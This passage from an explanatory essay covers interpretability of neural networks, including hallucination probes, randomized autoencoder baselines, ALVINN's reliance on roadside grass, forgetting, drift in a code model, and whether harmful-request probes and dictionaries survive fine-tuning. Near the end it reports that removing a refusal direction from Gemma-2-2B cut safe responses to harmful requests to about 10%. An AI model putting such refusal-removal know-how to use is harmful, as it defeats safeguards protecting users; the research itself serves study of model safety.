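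The researchers asked each question ten times and kept the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a probe to tell the two groups apart using all 348,160 of the model's feedforward neurons. The training penalized the total size of the probe's weights, which set nearly all of them to zero. For Gemma 3 4B, nine neurons had nonzero weights for trivia questions, eight for biomedical questions and four for a set of general web questions.

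The finding that probes can detect wrong answers was confirmed. AUROC is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemma's probes scored 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on web questions.

But the neurons were not unique, and the penalty helps explain why. If two neurons always have the same activation, putting a weight of 1 on one of them adds 1 to the penalty, and so does putting ½ on each. Small accidents in the data therefore determine which neuron the probe keeps. A penalty on squared weights would favour splitting the weight between them, because (½)² + (½)² is only ½.

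Cavus and colleagues checked for this in several ways:

- Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out.
- They trained the probe again on resampled versions of the data. When they compared two of the resulting sets, on average only 45–69% of the neurons in either set were in both.
- With a penalty on squared weights instead, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were still among the highest-ranked.

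The trivia and biomedical probes shared four neurons. With so many to choose from, that would almost never happen by chance, so the selection wasn't arbitrary either. No neuron appeared in all three probes.

The evidence that these neurons affect the answers is weaker than the evidence for detection. Switching off the nine trivia neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop compared with no intervention. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with the choice of neurons. The significance test did not compare the nine neurons with the random ones. The drop is also odd because removing a cause of false answers should raise accuracy, though the probe may have kept some neurons that indicate correct answers.

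### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

An explanation can also come from the tool or the data rather than from anything the network has learned. To test for this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on versions with random weights. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

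They made three kinds of random versions of the model. The first replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. The second did the same but kept the original tables that convert between tokens and lists of numbers. The third was the model before training. As a further control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

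For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 units and used the labels to predict where the units were active. With the noise control, these predictions were close to chance, as expected. With random weights, they were often about as good as for the trained model. The results for trained and random weights overlapped for the largest Pythia model and differed more for the smallest models. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random weights. A good average on these measures therefore doesn't show that the units reflect anything the model has learned.

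A random network still responds to the word "bridge" consistently, so an autoencoder can find a unit for it and a language model can label that unit correctly. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with an input that is a sparse mixture of features, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which is a mixture of the same features along different directions.

Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference: units from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens in every layer, while units from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. They accept that autoencoders may well find real features in trained models, and object only to using average scores as proof. They tested only one family of models and used one language model to write the labels.

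Individual examples can still be good evidence even when this objection undermines the averages. For example, it is hard to see how random weights could produce a unit that responds to "rihgt" in three programming languages but ignores it in English.

### Randomizing the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and autoencoders of 73,728 units. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained the rest of the autoencoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights instead. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move during training, but only up to about 37° from their random starting points.

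Randomized autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones on several measures. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a known concept with a single unit, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. In the causal editing test, researchers might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

The version with movable directions produced some of the closest matches, but it is less random than it sounds because its directions have plenty of room to learn. A direction that has turned by 37° can have an overlap of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in this model typically overlap by about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the decoder completely, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the causal editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60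 in another. Ordinary autoencoders therefore beat a random dictionary on these tests, though a random dictionary still does surprisingly well.

The editing result matters because researchers usually answer doubts about labels with causal tests. A search over tens of thousands of directions will often find a combination with the desired effect, even if no single direction means anything. Causal tests therefore need a random comparison as much as labelling tests do. They are also more convincing when researchers predict one unit's effect in advance, as Templeton and colleagues did with the code-error unit.

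Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. When the features varied in frequency, as they do in real text, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the best recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them, but another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

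The 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore weak evidence of how many of its units match features the model really has. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests rather than sparse autoencoders in general, and they recommend comparing any new design with at least their randomized versions.

### Checks before reading a neuron

Similar checks work for single neurons. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measures how neurons in a code-writing model respond to parts of the Python language. For the "for" loop, he generates one set of programs that contain such loops and another where the word "for" appears elsewhere, such as in a comment. He then takes the difference between each neuron's average activations on the two sets and divides it by how much that neuron's activation varies on ordinary code.

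He runs nine checks before trusting the results. Two of them determine whether he uses the measurement. One shuffles the labels of the two sets, and the other compares two halves of the same set. Neither should produce a real difference, so the actual measurement has to be larger than 95% of the differences these checks produce. Out of 188 Python constructs, 19 failed at this stage.

The other checks limit what he can claim. For example, he generates a second batch of programs in the same way to see whether the same neurons stand out, and he tests whether longer programs change the answer. He also takes the same measurements on an untrained network. These checks should catch many artefacts and unstable results, but they don't show that the model uses the neurons he finds, or that no others would do as well. He would have to remove those neurons to test either claim.

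### Good enough for what?

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether rival explanations are a problem at all. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to be good enough for a stated use, such as predicting or changing a model's behaviour. They point to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

This seems right for narrow uses. A hospital that wants to flag doubtful answers to biomedical questions needs a probe that works reliably on those questions, and it doesn't matter whether other neurons would work equally well. An engineer who wants to prevent false answers by deleting neurons has a harder task, because other neurons with similar activity might still produce them.

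Using explanations to check safety is much more demanding. Templeton and colleagues describe the hope that interpretability could act as a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that seems safe in training will stay safe once people use it. An explanation used this way has to hold for inputs unlike the ones researchers tested, and has to include any mechanism that might cause harm, even one that is almost never active. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that would help. Researchers who leave part of a network out of an explanation would have to show by experiment that leaving it out makes no difference.

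## How a network adapts when its environment changes

An explanation of a network applies to the weights it had when researchers studied it, but those weights often change because the network's environment does. When a manufacturer brings out new products, for example, or a self-driving car reaches an unfamiliar kind of road, engineers usually train the network further on examples from the new situation. (A language model can also adapt to instructions in its input without changing its weights.) Each step of further training changes many weights at once, and network A is small enough to show all of the changes.

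### One training step on nine numbers

Suppose again that the customer for network A now wants a 1 whenever at least one input is on. The network's answer has to change only when both inputs are on, from 0 to 1. Retraining the last weight alone can do this, but ordinary training adjusts all nine numbers, including the output bias c, which starts at 0.

Let the loss be ½(y − target)². Its slope with respect to the output is y − target, which is 0 − 1 = −1 when both inputs are on. The training procedure then works backwards through the network to find the slope for every weight and bias, a calculation that researchers call *backpropagation*:

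- For a weight that leaves a hidden neuron, the slope is −1 times the neuron's activation. The activations are h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the slopes are −2 and −1.
- For a weight that enters a hidden neuron, the slope is −1 times the input times the neuron's outgoing weight. Both inputs are 1, so the slopes are −1 for h1 and −1 × −2 = 2 for h2.
- A bias works like a weight on an input that is always 1, so the slopes are −1 for the bias of h1, 2 for the bias of h2 and −1 for c.

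The procedure multiplies each slope by a small step size, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from the old number:

| Number | Before | Slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both incoming weights of h1 | 1 | −1 | 1.05 |
| Bias of h1 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 |
| Both incoming weights of h2 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Bias of h2 | −1 | 2 | −1.1 |
| Outgoing weight of h1 | 1 | −2 | 1.1 |
| Outgoing weight of h2 | −2 | −1 | −1.95 |
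| Output bias c | 0 | −1 | 0.05 |

The network is now:

h1 = max(0, 1.05x1 + 1.05x2 + 0.05)

h2 = max(0, 0.9x1 + 0.9x2 − 1.1)

y = 1.1·h1 − 1.95·h2 + 0.05

With both inputs on, this gives 1.1 × 2.15 − 1.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 = 1.05. If the customer counts any output above one half as a 1, a single step has fixed the network without anyone having to work out which of the nine numbers caused the error.

However, the new rule does not appear in any one of the new numbers. The network now subtracts 1.365 when both inputs are on, mostly because h2 responds less strongly. Someone who compared the two files might think that it still subtracts about 2, because the −2 has only changed to −1.95. All nine numbers contributed to the rise of 1.05 in the output. The outgoing weight of h1 and the three numbers that feed into h2 added 0.2 each, and the other five added 0.05 each.

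The step also moved answers that were already right, because h1 and c affect the output for other inputs too. The last two columns show what a second step does, depending on the examples it uses:

| Inputs on | Target | Before | After one step | Second step, same example | Second step, all four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
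| Both | 1 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Training again on the same example leaves the other answers almost as wrong as before, because the loss measures only the error on that example. Training on all four examples reduces the errors in the other answers but temporarily makes the new answer less accurate. Updating a network therefore requires examples of what should stay the same as well as what should change.

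### Twelve rule changes a day

The owner of a rule-based program would change its one line instead, but changing a real expert system takes much more work. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a program called XCON, originally R1, to check orders for its computers. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how the program took a customer's order, worked out which parts to add or substitute, and drew diagrams of how the roughly 90 components fitted together. DEC's manufacturing staff began using it regularly in January 1980.

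After seven years, XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year (Soloway 1987, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*). That is roughly 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language and began to rewrite the program in it. Wright (1993) reports a similar DEC estimate, that 40–50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year, and says the approach's most serious drawback is the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent.

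Each of those changes was at least readable. If a new disk drive only fits in a certain cabinet, a maintainer who knows this can write it down as a rule, and a colleague can check the rule against the product manual. But someone has to know that fact first. The program as a whole can also be hard to understand even when every rule is readable, because the maintainer has to know whether any of the other 6,199 rules will interfere with the new one.

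A neural network wouldn't necessarily have made DEC's job easier. It would have needed examples of correct orders that included the new drive, and a new product has no past orders. An expert would have had to configure many computers by hand to teach the network a rule that fits in one sentence. Training has the advantage when examples are easier to get than rules. For example, most drivers can stay on a road but would struggle to write down how they do it.

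### Learning a road in five minutes

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Dean Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. *ALVINN* reports that half an hour of training produced a fairly successful driver, while other groups at the university had needed many months to program and tune a system by hand to a similar level. The comparison somewhat favors the network because it leaves out the work of building the program that drew the roads. The hand-built system drove the same path twice as fast, though it ran on a more powerful computer.

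*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how he later replaced the artificial pictures with live driving. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five hidden neurons, and had one output for each of 30 steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right. It had 4,950 weights, not counting biases. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour, and the network learned to match the driver's steering for each image. After about 50 rounds of training, which took around five minutes, the network could steer by itself, even on parts of the road it had not seen.

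The human driver kept the van so close to the middle of the road that the training data had no examples of recovering from a mistake. To supply them, the software shifted each image sideways to make 14 more, as if the van had strayed by various distances, and calculated the steering that would bring the van back.

Pomerleau used the same procedure to train networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. He points out that for each new kind of road, a programmer would have had to decide which features of the image matter, write software to detect them, and write a method for steering by them. Training did this work instead. In the highway network, the hidden neurons came to respond to the painted lines, while in the networks for single-lane roads they came to respond to the road's edges or to road-shaped areas.

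However, these were separate networks. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that it was more efficient to train one for each type of road than a single network for all of them. ALVINN is therefore better evidence that a network can learn a new task quickly than that it can keep learning new tasks without losing the old ones.

### The grass and the bridge

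The best-known failure happened on a four-lane divided highway, after the network had trained on a stretch of about two miles. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, reports that the network drove for about four miles before reaching a bridge with concrete barriers along its sides, where the vehicle swerved dramatically and the safety driver had to take over. The vehicle was a Humvee rather than the Chevrolet van, according to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016).

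The network had been relying on grass. Throughout the training stretch, grass to the left of the road appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The triangle was larger the further left the vehicle was, so its size was a good guide to how far to steer right. On the bridge, a barrier replaced the grass. Guardrails caused similar trouble. In a test on 180 images, the steering error more than doubled on the 32 that contained a guardrail.

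A diagram of the network's weights showed the problem. The weights from the upper corners of the image were large, while the network largely ignored the centre and bottom. Scientific American says instead that he found the cause only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. Both accounts could be true, since a diagram is easier to read once someone suspects that the grass is the cause.

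Pomerleau doubted that training the network on a longer drive would be enough. Bridges are rare, so a network could still achieve a lower average error by using the grass everywhere, even if it made a few large mistakes. He first tried a standard technique, adding random noise to every pixel, but this made the steering worse. The noise hid the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible, so the network relied on the grass even more.

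He then wrote a program that altered the training images more realistically. Three out of every four times the network saw an image, the program changed the brightness of an existing patch or added a new one, usually near the upper corners. It made the shapes of new patches plausible by partly following the pattern of weights leading into one of the network's hidden neurons. The patches looked something like passing cars or guardrails, and the network learned to ignore them because they were unrelated to the correct steering. The network's best run on the same highway was 21.2 miles, including the bridge, and ended where the width of the road changed.

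The gradient steps were automatic in this repair, as in network A, but choosing what to train on was not. He had to understand that grass was an unreliable guide and then find a way to show that in the training pictures. The maintainer of a rule-based driving program could simply have deleted any rule about grass. But the program would probably have had such a rule only if a programmer had thought of steering by the grass, which is not an obvious idea.

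### Forgetting earlier tasks

When Network A trained on only one input, its answers for the others got worse. ALVINN faced the same problem during a single drive. Pomerleau warns that a long straight stretch near the end of training would make the network "forget" what it had learned about curves and always steer straight ahead. He therefore kept a store of 200 training images. When 15 new ones arrived, each replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so images of curves stayed in the store even on a straight road.

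In Pomerleau's measurements, the vehicle drove on average 28.9 cm to the right of the road's centre without the store, with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. With the store, the average was 2.7 cm and the standard deviation was 14.8 cm.

Researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting* when a network loses most of its ability at an old task while learning a new one. It happens because the loss depends only on the current examples, so its slope reflects how changing a shared weight would help with the new task but not how it would harm the old one. This can happen even when the network has room for both tasks. For example, ALVINN networks trained on a road only with snow or only without it couldn't drive in the other condition, but a single network could drive in both when its training images included both.

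Storing old examples is practical for a van with 200 small pictures. It is harder for a company fine-tuning a model that someone else trained, because it may not have the original data. More examples of the new task can also help, as they did when Bushnaq and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to complete emoticons differently.

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, December 2025), a review, still describes forgetting as the default result when a network learns tasks one after another without special measures. Some of these measures protect the weights that matter most for old tasks, and others allow only changes that leave the old representations alone. Both kinds limit what training can change, so the network loses some of the freedom that made it easy to adapt.

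### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones. This is called *loss of plasticity*. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues showed that standard networks gradually learn less well over a long series of tasks.

Network A illustrates one way this happens. Suppose the training step for the case where both inputs are on had used a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.05. The incoming weights of h2 would have fallen from 1 to 0, and its bias from −1 to −2. Its total would then be −2 for every input, so it would always be off.

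Further training can't turn the neuron back on. The slope for its outgoing weight is the error times its activation, and its activation is now always zero. The slopes for its incoming weights and bias are also zero, because a small change to any of them leaves the neuron off. If the customer changed their mind and asked for XOR again, the network could never relearn it. XOR requires the output to rise and then fall as the inputs increase, and a network with one working hidden neuron can only do one or the other.

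An engineer would notice such a crude mistake, because the same step also moves the answer for both inputs to 7.5. But in a large network, neurons could stop working one at a time over many updates with little visible effect. Inactive neurons are only one possible cause of lost plasticity. One type of remedy is to occasionally reset some weights during training to random values like the ones they started with, which would give h2 another chance to become useful.

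Van der Veldt and colleagues point out, however, that a network that kept pulling its weights back towards their starting values would eventually forget what it had learned, unless something maintained its skills. Protecting old weights creates the opposite problem, because it leaves less of the network free to learn. They observe that current methods mostly deal with one problem at a time. They think a network could in principle avoid both, but its representations of old tasks would then probably keep changing even while its performance stayed the same.

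### Do adaptability and opacity have the same cause?

It is common to explain the difficulty of reading networks by the way they learn. Scientific American gives a version of this argument: a network learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections, so what it knows ends up spread across them instead of in one place. There is something to this, but it combines several properties that don't always occur together:

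| System | Small steps can adjust it | Same parts serve many cases | Someone chose what the parts mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with one stored answer per input | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear model with named inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| XCON | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network | Yes | Yes | No |

Gradient steps need numbers that can change by small amounts. XCON's rules couldn't change that way, so gradient steps couldn't train them. But a system with adjustable numbers can still be easy to interpret. A table for XOR, for example, could store the four answers as 0, 1, 1 and 0. If the correct answer when both inputs are on changed to 1, training on that example would move the last number towards 1 without affecting the others. Anyone could read the table before and after the update, and training on one example would never erase the answers to the others.

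The lookup table learns nothing about inputs that weren't in its training data. To cover every possible image of 960 pixels, each either black or white, it would need 2⁹⁶⁰ entries, a number with 289 digits. ALVINN could learn from a few minutes of driving because it used the same weights for every image. Pomerleau found that a network trained on the bicycle path could also drive it in the opposite direction, and that a network trained in sunny, cloudy or rainy weather could drive in the other two.

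Sharing weights across cases also lets new training damage old skills, and it makes a network harder to read because the effect of each weight depends on all the cases it serves. But a linear model shares its weights across all cases and can still be fairly readable because its inputs have names, although Lipton's flu model shows that the names can be misleading. People could also read each of XCON's rules, even though the rules applied to many different orders.

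**The lack of assigned meanings** seems to explain the most about how a network adapts. A linear model can only change how much weight it gives to features someone has already chosen. In *Efficient Training*, Pomerleau makes a similar point about a German system by Dickmanns and Zapp, which followed features such as painted lines and drove at up to 60 miles per hour on the autobahn. He thought it had given up much of its generality to do so, though he was describing a competitor.

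With ALVINN, by contrast, "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features", as Pomerleau puts it. He could therefore move it from a dirt road to a highway without writing new software, but the network could also start to steer by the grass without anyone knowing. If a programmer had needed to approve every feature, someone could have found the grass among them and removed it, but ALVINN would have taken much longer to learn each road.

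So adaptability and opacity do share a cause. Training can use whatever features reduce the loss, and it doesn't have to record which ones it used. This helps a network adapt, but it also means that anyone interpreting the network has to discover its features afterwards. This explanation is narrower than saying that networks store information in many connections.

Pomerleau argued that networks are not just black boxes, and he could interpret several of ALVINN's hidden neurons from their weights. One detected the left edge of the road, though he was puzzled that it also had large weights from the far right of the image. Another neuron's role was unclear from its weights, so he showed the network roads at many positions and angles and recorded how the neuron responded. ALVINN learned to drive on a road in five minutes and was still partly interpretable, probably because it had only a handful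 of hidden neurons. Much larger networks are harder to interpret partly because of their size.

A network can also be hard to interpret without being adaptable. After the oversized step, network A can't relearn XOR no matter how long it trains, yet its nine numbers are no easier to interpret than before.

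## What happens to an interpretation when the network is updated

A training step can change how a neuron affects the output without changing which inputs activate it. Suppose someone had studied network A, the XOR network, before the training step in the previous section and had made three claims about its neuron h2: that it is active only when both inputs are on, that a probe can therefore detect that case by checking whether h2 is above one half, and that h2 cancels the contribution of h1, so the output is 0 when both inputs are on. After the step, h2 is 0.7 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so the first two claims still hold. The third is false, because the output when both inputs are on is now 1.05.

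Larger networks can also change in the opposite way, keeping the same behaviour but using different neurons. Neuroscientists call this *representational drift*, and have observed it in rodents, songbirds, zebrafish and humans. Van der Veldt and colleagues define it as a change in how neurons represent a task while performance stays the same, where the changes accumulate instead of reverting to the original state. If language models drift, a list of what each neuron does could go out of date without any visible change in the model's behaviour.

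### The neurons behind a "for" loop

Wilam (2026) looked for drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for code, in *Representational drift in a code model*. He used copies of the model saved at 35 points during its initial training, from about 4 billion tokens to 2 trillion. In each copy he examined 169 *constructs*, which are pieces of Python such as the "for" loop or the function "len". He measured each neuron's response to each construct using the method from *Calibrated concept profiles*. A construct's *carriers* are the 5% of neurons that respond to it most strongly, or 7,373 of the model's 147,456. When he repeated the measurement on the same copy with different surrounding code, the two sets of carriers overlapped by 84%, so he treated the other 16% as noise.

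The model's behaviour settled early, at least for the 16 constructs where Wilam could measure it. The grammar of these constructs limits what comes next; for example, a colon has to follow "for x in y". The loss at such positions had stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training. After that, 20 of the 24 losses he tracked stayed flat and four rose.

The model's dependence on the carriers kept growing, however. Removing the current carriers of one of these constructs raised the loss more than removing the same number of random neurons. The median difference grew from 0.06 nats at the first saved copy to 0.25 at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training. An extra 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about a third.

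The set of carriers was still changing at the end of training for all 169 constructs. Late in training, about 30% of a construct's carriers dropped out over 20,000–30,000 training steps, on top of the 16% that is noise. This was down from 40% earlier, so the change was slowing.

Only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end. Wilam also tested whether the old set still had an effect by removing it from the finished model. The loss rose by 0.14 nats more than when he removed random neurons, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.42, and he concludes that the old set can't be told apart from a random one. The old carriers may still have had some effect, since the best estimate is above zero and he could run the test for only 14 constructs. The evidence is clearer that they mattered less than the current carriers, by a median of 0.28 nats.

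Wilam's evidence that the carriers never settled is also limited, because his method could have missed slow settling towards the end. When he inserted artificial settling into the data, the method caught 99% of abrupt cases but missed every gradual case that he placed at 1 trillion tokens or later. However, he is unlikely to have chosen his analysis to produce drift, because he had written down beforehand that he expected the carriers to settle, along with nine predictions about when and in what order.

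### A changing sample from a lasting pool

Each construct seems to have a lasting pool of neurons that can carry it, and its carriers at any moment are a changing sample from that pool. Neurons that dropped out of a construct's set of carriers later returned 57% of the time, while similar neurons that were also outside the set entered it 17% of the time. The set as a whole never came back, and for 167 of the 169 constructs, each set was always most similar to one from a neighbouring copy.

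Wilam considers five possible causes and thinks the best supported is that many sets of neurons can do the same job, so training noise moves the model from one set to another. The four-neuron network that blends the answers of networks A and B is a small example, because it computes XOR whatever the proportions. If training on something else shifted the blend from all A to all B, a different pair of neurons would compute XOR, and testing only the four usual inputs would not reveal the change.

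Another possible cause is close to Cammarata's idea of recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning widens from one thing to related things. If this caused the change, neurons that stopped carrying one construct should start responding to related ones. After correcting for how he built his test programs, Wilam found that these neurons started responding to related constructs no more than to unrelated ones.

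All of this evidence comes from a preprint on one training run of one small model, and other measurements are mixed. According to Wilam's review, a study of a model with 7 billion parameters found that the neurons most important for a set of facts overlapped by at most 10% between copies of the model saved tens of thousands of training steps apart. But Nandan and colleagues studied the small minority of neurons that different GPT-2 models share, and found that over 80% of these persisted through a long stretch of training. A specialized neuron with a clear function may well be safer to label than a member of a set of 7,373.

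A model changes most during initial training. Developers usually publish or deploy it only afterwards, and later updates tend to be much smaller, so an interpretation of the released model might stay accurate for longer.

### A probe that still works after the model has changed

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested this for probes that detect harmful requests. He trained a probe on each of four *base models*, which are language models that have only learned to predict text, and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model: the developer's chat model and a *distilled* reasoning model. DeepSeek made each distilled model by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples selected with the help of its larger model R1.

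The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, it includes "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt that were absent from its training data. He scored the probes by AUC (called AUROC for the hallucination probes), which here measures how reliably a probe scores unsafe prompts higher than safe ones.

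To measure how much each model had changed, he took the difference between its average activations for unsafe and safe prompts. This difference is a direction in the space of activations. In the successors, it had rotated by 17° to 35° from its direction in the base model. Yet the AUC of the old probe changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The results for the distilled models, which had rotated the most as a group, were:

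| Base model | Probe on the base model | Same probe on the distilled model | New probe on the distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The fourth column makes the result a little less impressive. The successors were easier to probe than the base models, which hid part of the drop in the old probe's score caused by the rotation. On each of the eight successors, a newly trained probe would have scored between 0.006 and 0.033 higher than the old one.

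These losses are small because a probe only measures how far the activations lie along its own direction. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds, and the line between their centres rotates by an angle θ, the old probe still measures cos θ of the distance between them, or 82% for 35°. In the Llama case, that alone would lower the AUC from 0.930 to about 0.886. The measured value was 0.897, and the old probes did better than predicted on all four distilled models. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores.

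Tsatsos also measured 38 control directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between long and short prompts. These rotated by similar amounts in the distilled models, so the rotation doesn't show that distillation specifically disturbed the model's representation of harm.

The probe's cut-off is less reliable than its ranking. The AUC depends only on which prompts score higher than others, so it would stay the same if an update raised every score by 10, but a filter that blocks prompts that score above zero would then block far too many. Similarly, a cut-off of 0.8 for h2 in Network A's probe would have worked before the update and failed after it, although h2 was still highest when both inputs were on.

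Tsatsos also tried the probes on a second set of prompts, many of which sound harmful but are harmless. At the default cut-off, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of these harmless prompts in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones. An auditor could reuse such a probe after an update, but would need some new labelled prompts to set the cut-off again.

### Dictionaries from an older model

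Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few units from a large dictionary, take much more compute to train than probes. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested whether a dictionary trained on a base model still works on its chat version. On Mistral-7B it mostly did. When they replaced the chat model's activations in one layer with the old dictionary's reconstruction, the loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80, compared with 1.78 for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The two dictionaries differed more in how much of the variance in the activations they explained, which was 61% for the old one and 69% for the new one.

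The old dictionary also failed badly on a few unusually large activations, mostly at the start of a text. The results above exclude these activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. The researchers could repair the dictionary by training it further on 5 million tokens from the chat model, whereas training a new one took 800 million. On the first version of Gemma 2B, the old dictionary worked poorly, and the weights of the base and chat versions were unusually far apart.

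Dictionaries have also remained usable after some other changes. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the main matrices of two models and found the original dictionaries still worked, though slightly less well. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved dictionaries between models of different sizes by learning a simple map from one model's activations to the other's.

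But a dictionary that rebuilds the new model's activations doesn't necessarily have the right labels for it. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) compared six base models with their chat versions. The old dictionaries left 7–8% more of the variance unexplained on the chat models. Most of this came from switching to chat text, and only 2–3% from the change of model. On the tokens where the two versions' activations differed most, only 10–50% of the dictionary units active in either version were active in both. The old dictionaries could still describe the chat models, but often with different units for the same text.

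In a study of refusals in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, for example, researchers found the 64 units whose activity increased most for harmful requests and combined them into a single direction. When they removed this direction from the model's activations, the share of harmful requests that got a safe response fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then repeated the test with the 64 units that stood out in the base model, only five of which were among the first 64, and about 70% of the responses stayed safe.

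A researcher who had studied the base model would therefore probably have picked the wrong units from the dictionary, even though it contained the right ones. The units' labels could also be misleading, because fine-tuning had changed which texts activate each unit.

### When 96% similar is not very similar

Researchers sometimes check whether fine-tuning has changed a model by measuring the cosine similarity between its activations before and after. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, and the similarity stayed at 0.96 or above. But the activity of the units in a dictionary from the original model changed much more. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the similarity of their activity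 was 0.56 in a late layer.

The similarity of the activations could be this high even if most of them had changed completely. Tsatsos notes that a few of a language model's activations are typically far larger than the rest and dominate such comparisons. Suppose one activation is 10 and the others together have a length of 2. If an update leaves the large one alone and replaces the others with unrelated values of the same length, the similarity is still 100/104, or 0.96.

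However, the low similarity of the units may exaggerate the change, because each unit has a threshold and a slight change in the activations can switch it on or off. It would help to know how much random changes of the same size reduce the similarity.

The changes are also concentrated. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematical problems. The 100 units that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Deleting the most-changed units quickly made the model worse at mathematics, while deleting random ones did not. The researchers had identified 57 of the 100 before fine-tuning, by putting worked solutions in the model's prompt and noting which units changed. Someone with limited time could start by rechecking the labels of the 100 most-changed units, although three quarters of the change would be elsewhere.

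### How the neurons can change while the probe still works

Wilam's and Tsatsos's results can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose two neurons encode "this text is French" with activations of 0.71 each, and an update rotates this direction by 30°, to 0.26 and 0.97. The first neuron has lost almost two thirds of its activation. If we define a carrier as a neuron with an activation above 0.5, only one of the two carriers remains. But a probe that adds the two activations with equal weights still gets 87% of the original signal.

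The changes in the two studies may be similar in size. Wilam also compared each construct's full pattern of responses across all the neurons. After subtracting noise, he found that the cosine similarity between earlier and later patterns fell by about 0.24 over 50,000–100,000 steps late in training. A similarity of 0.76 corresponds to an angle of about 40°, compared with up to 35° for Tsatsos's safety directions. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things in different parts of the models.

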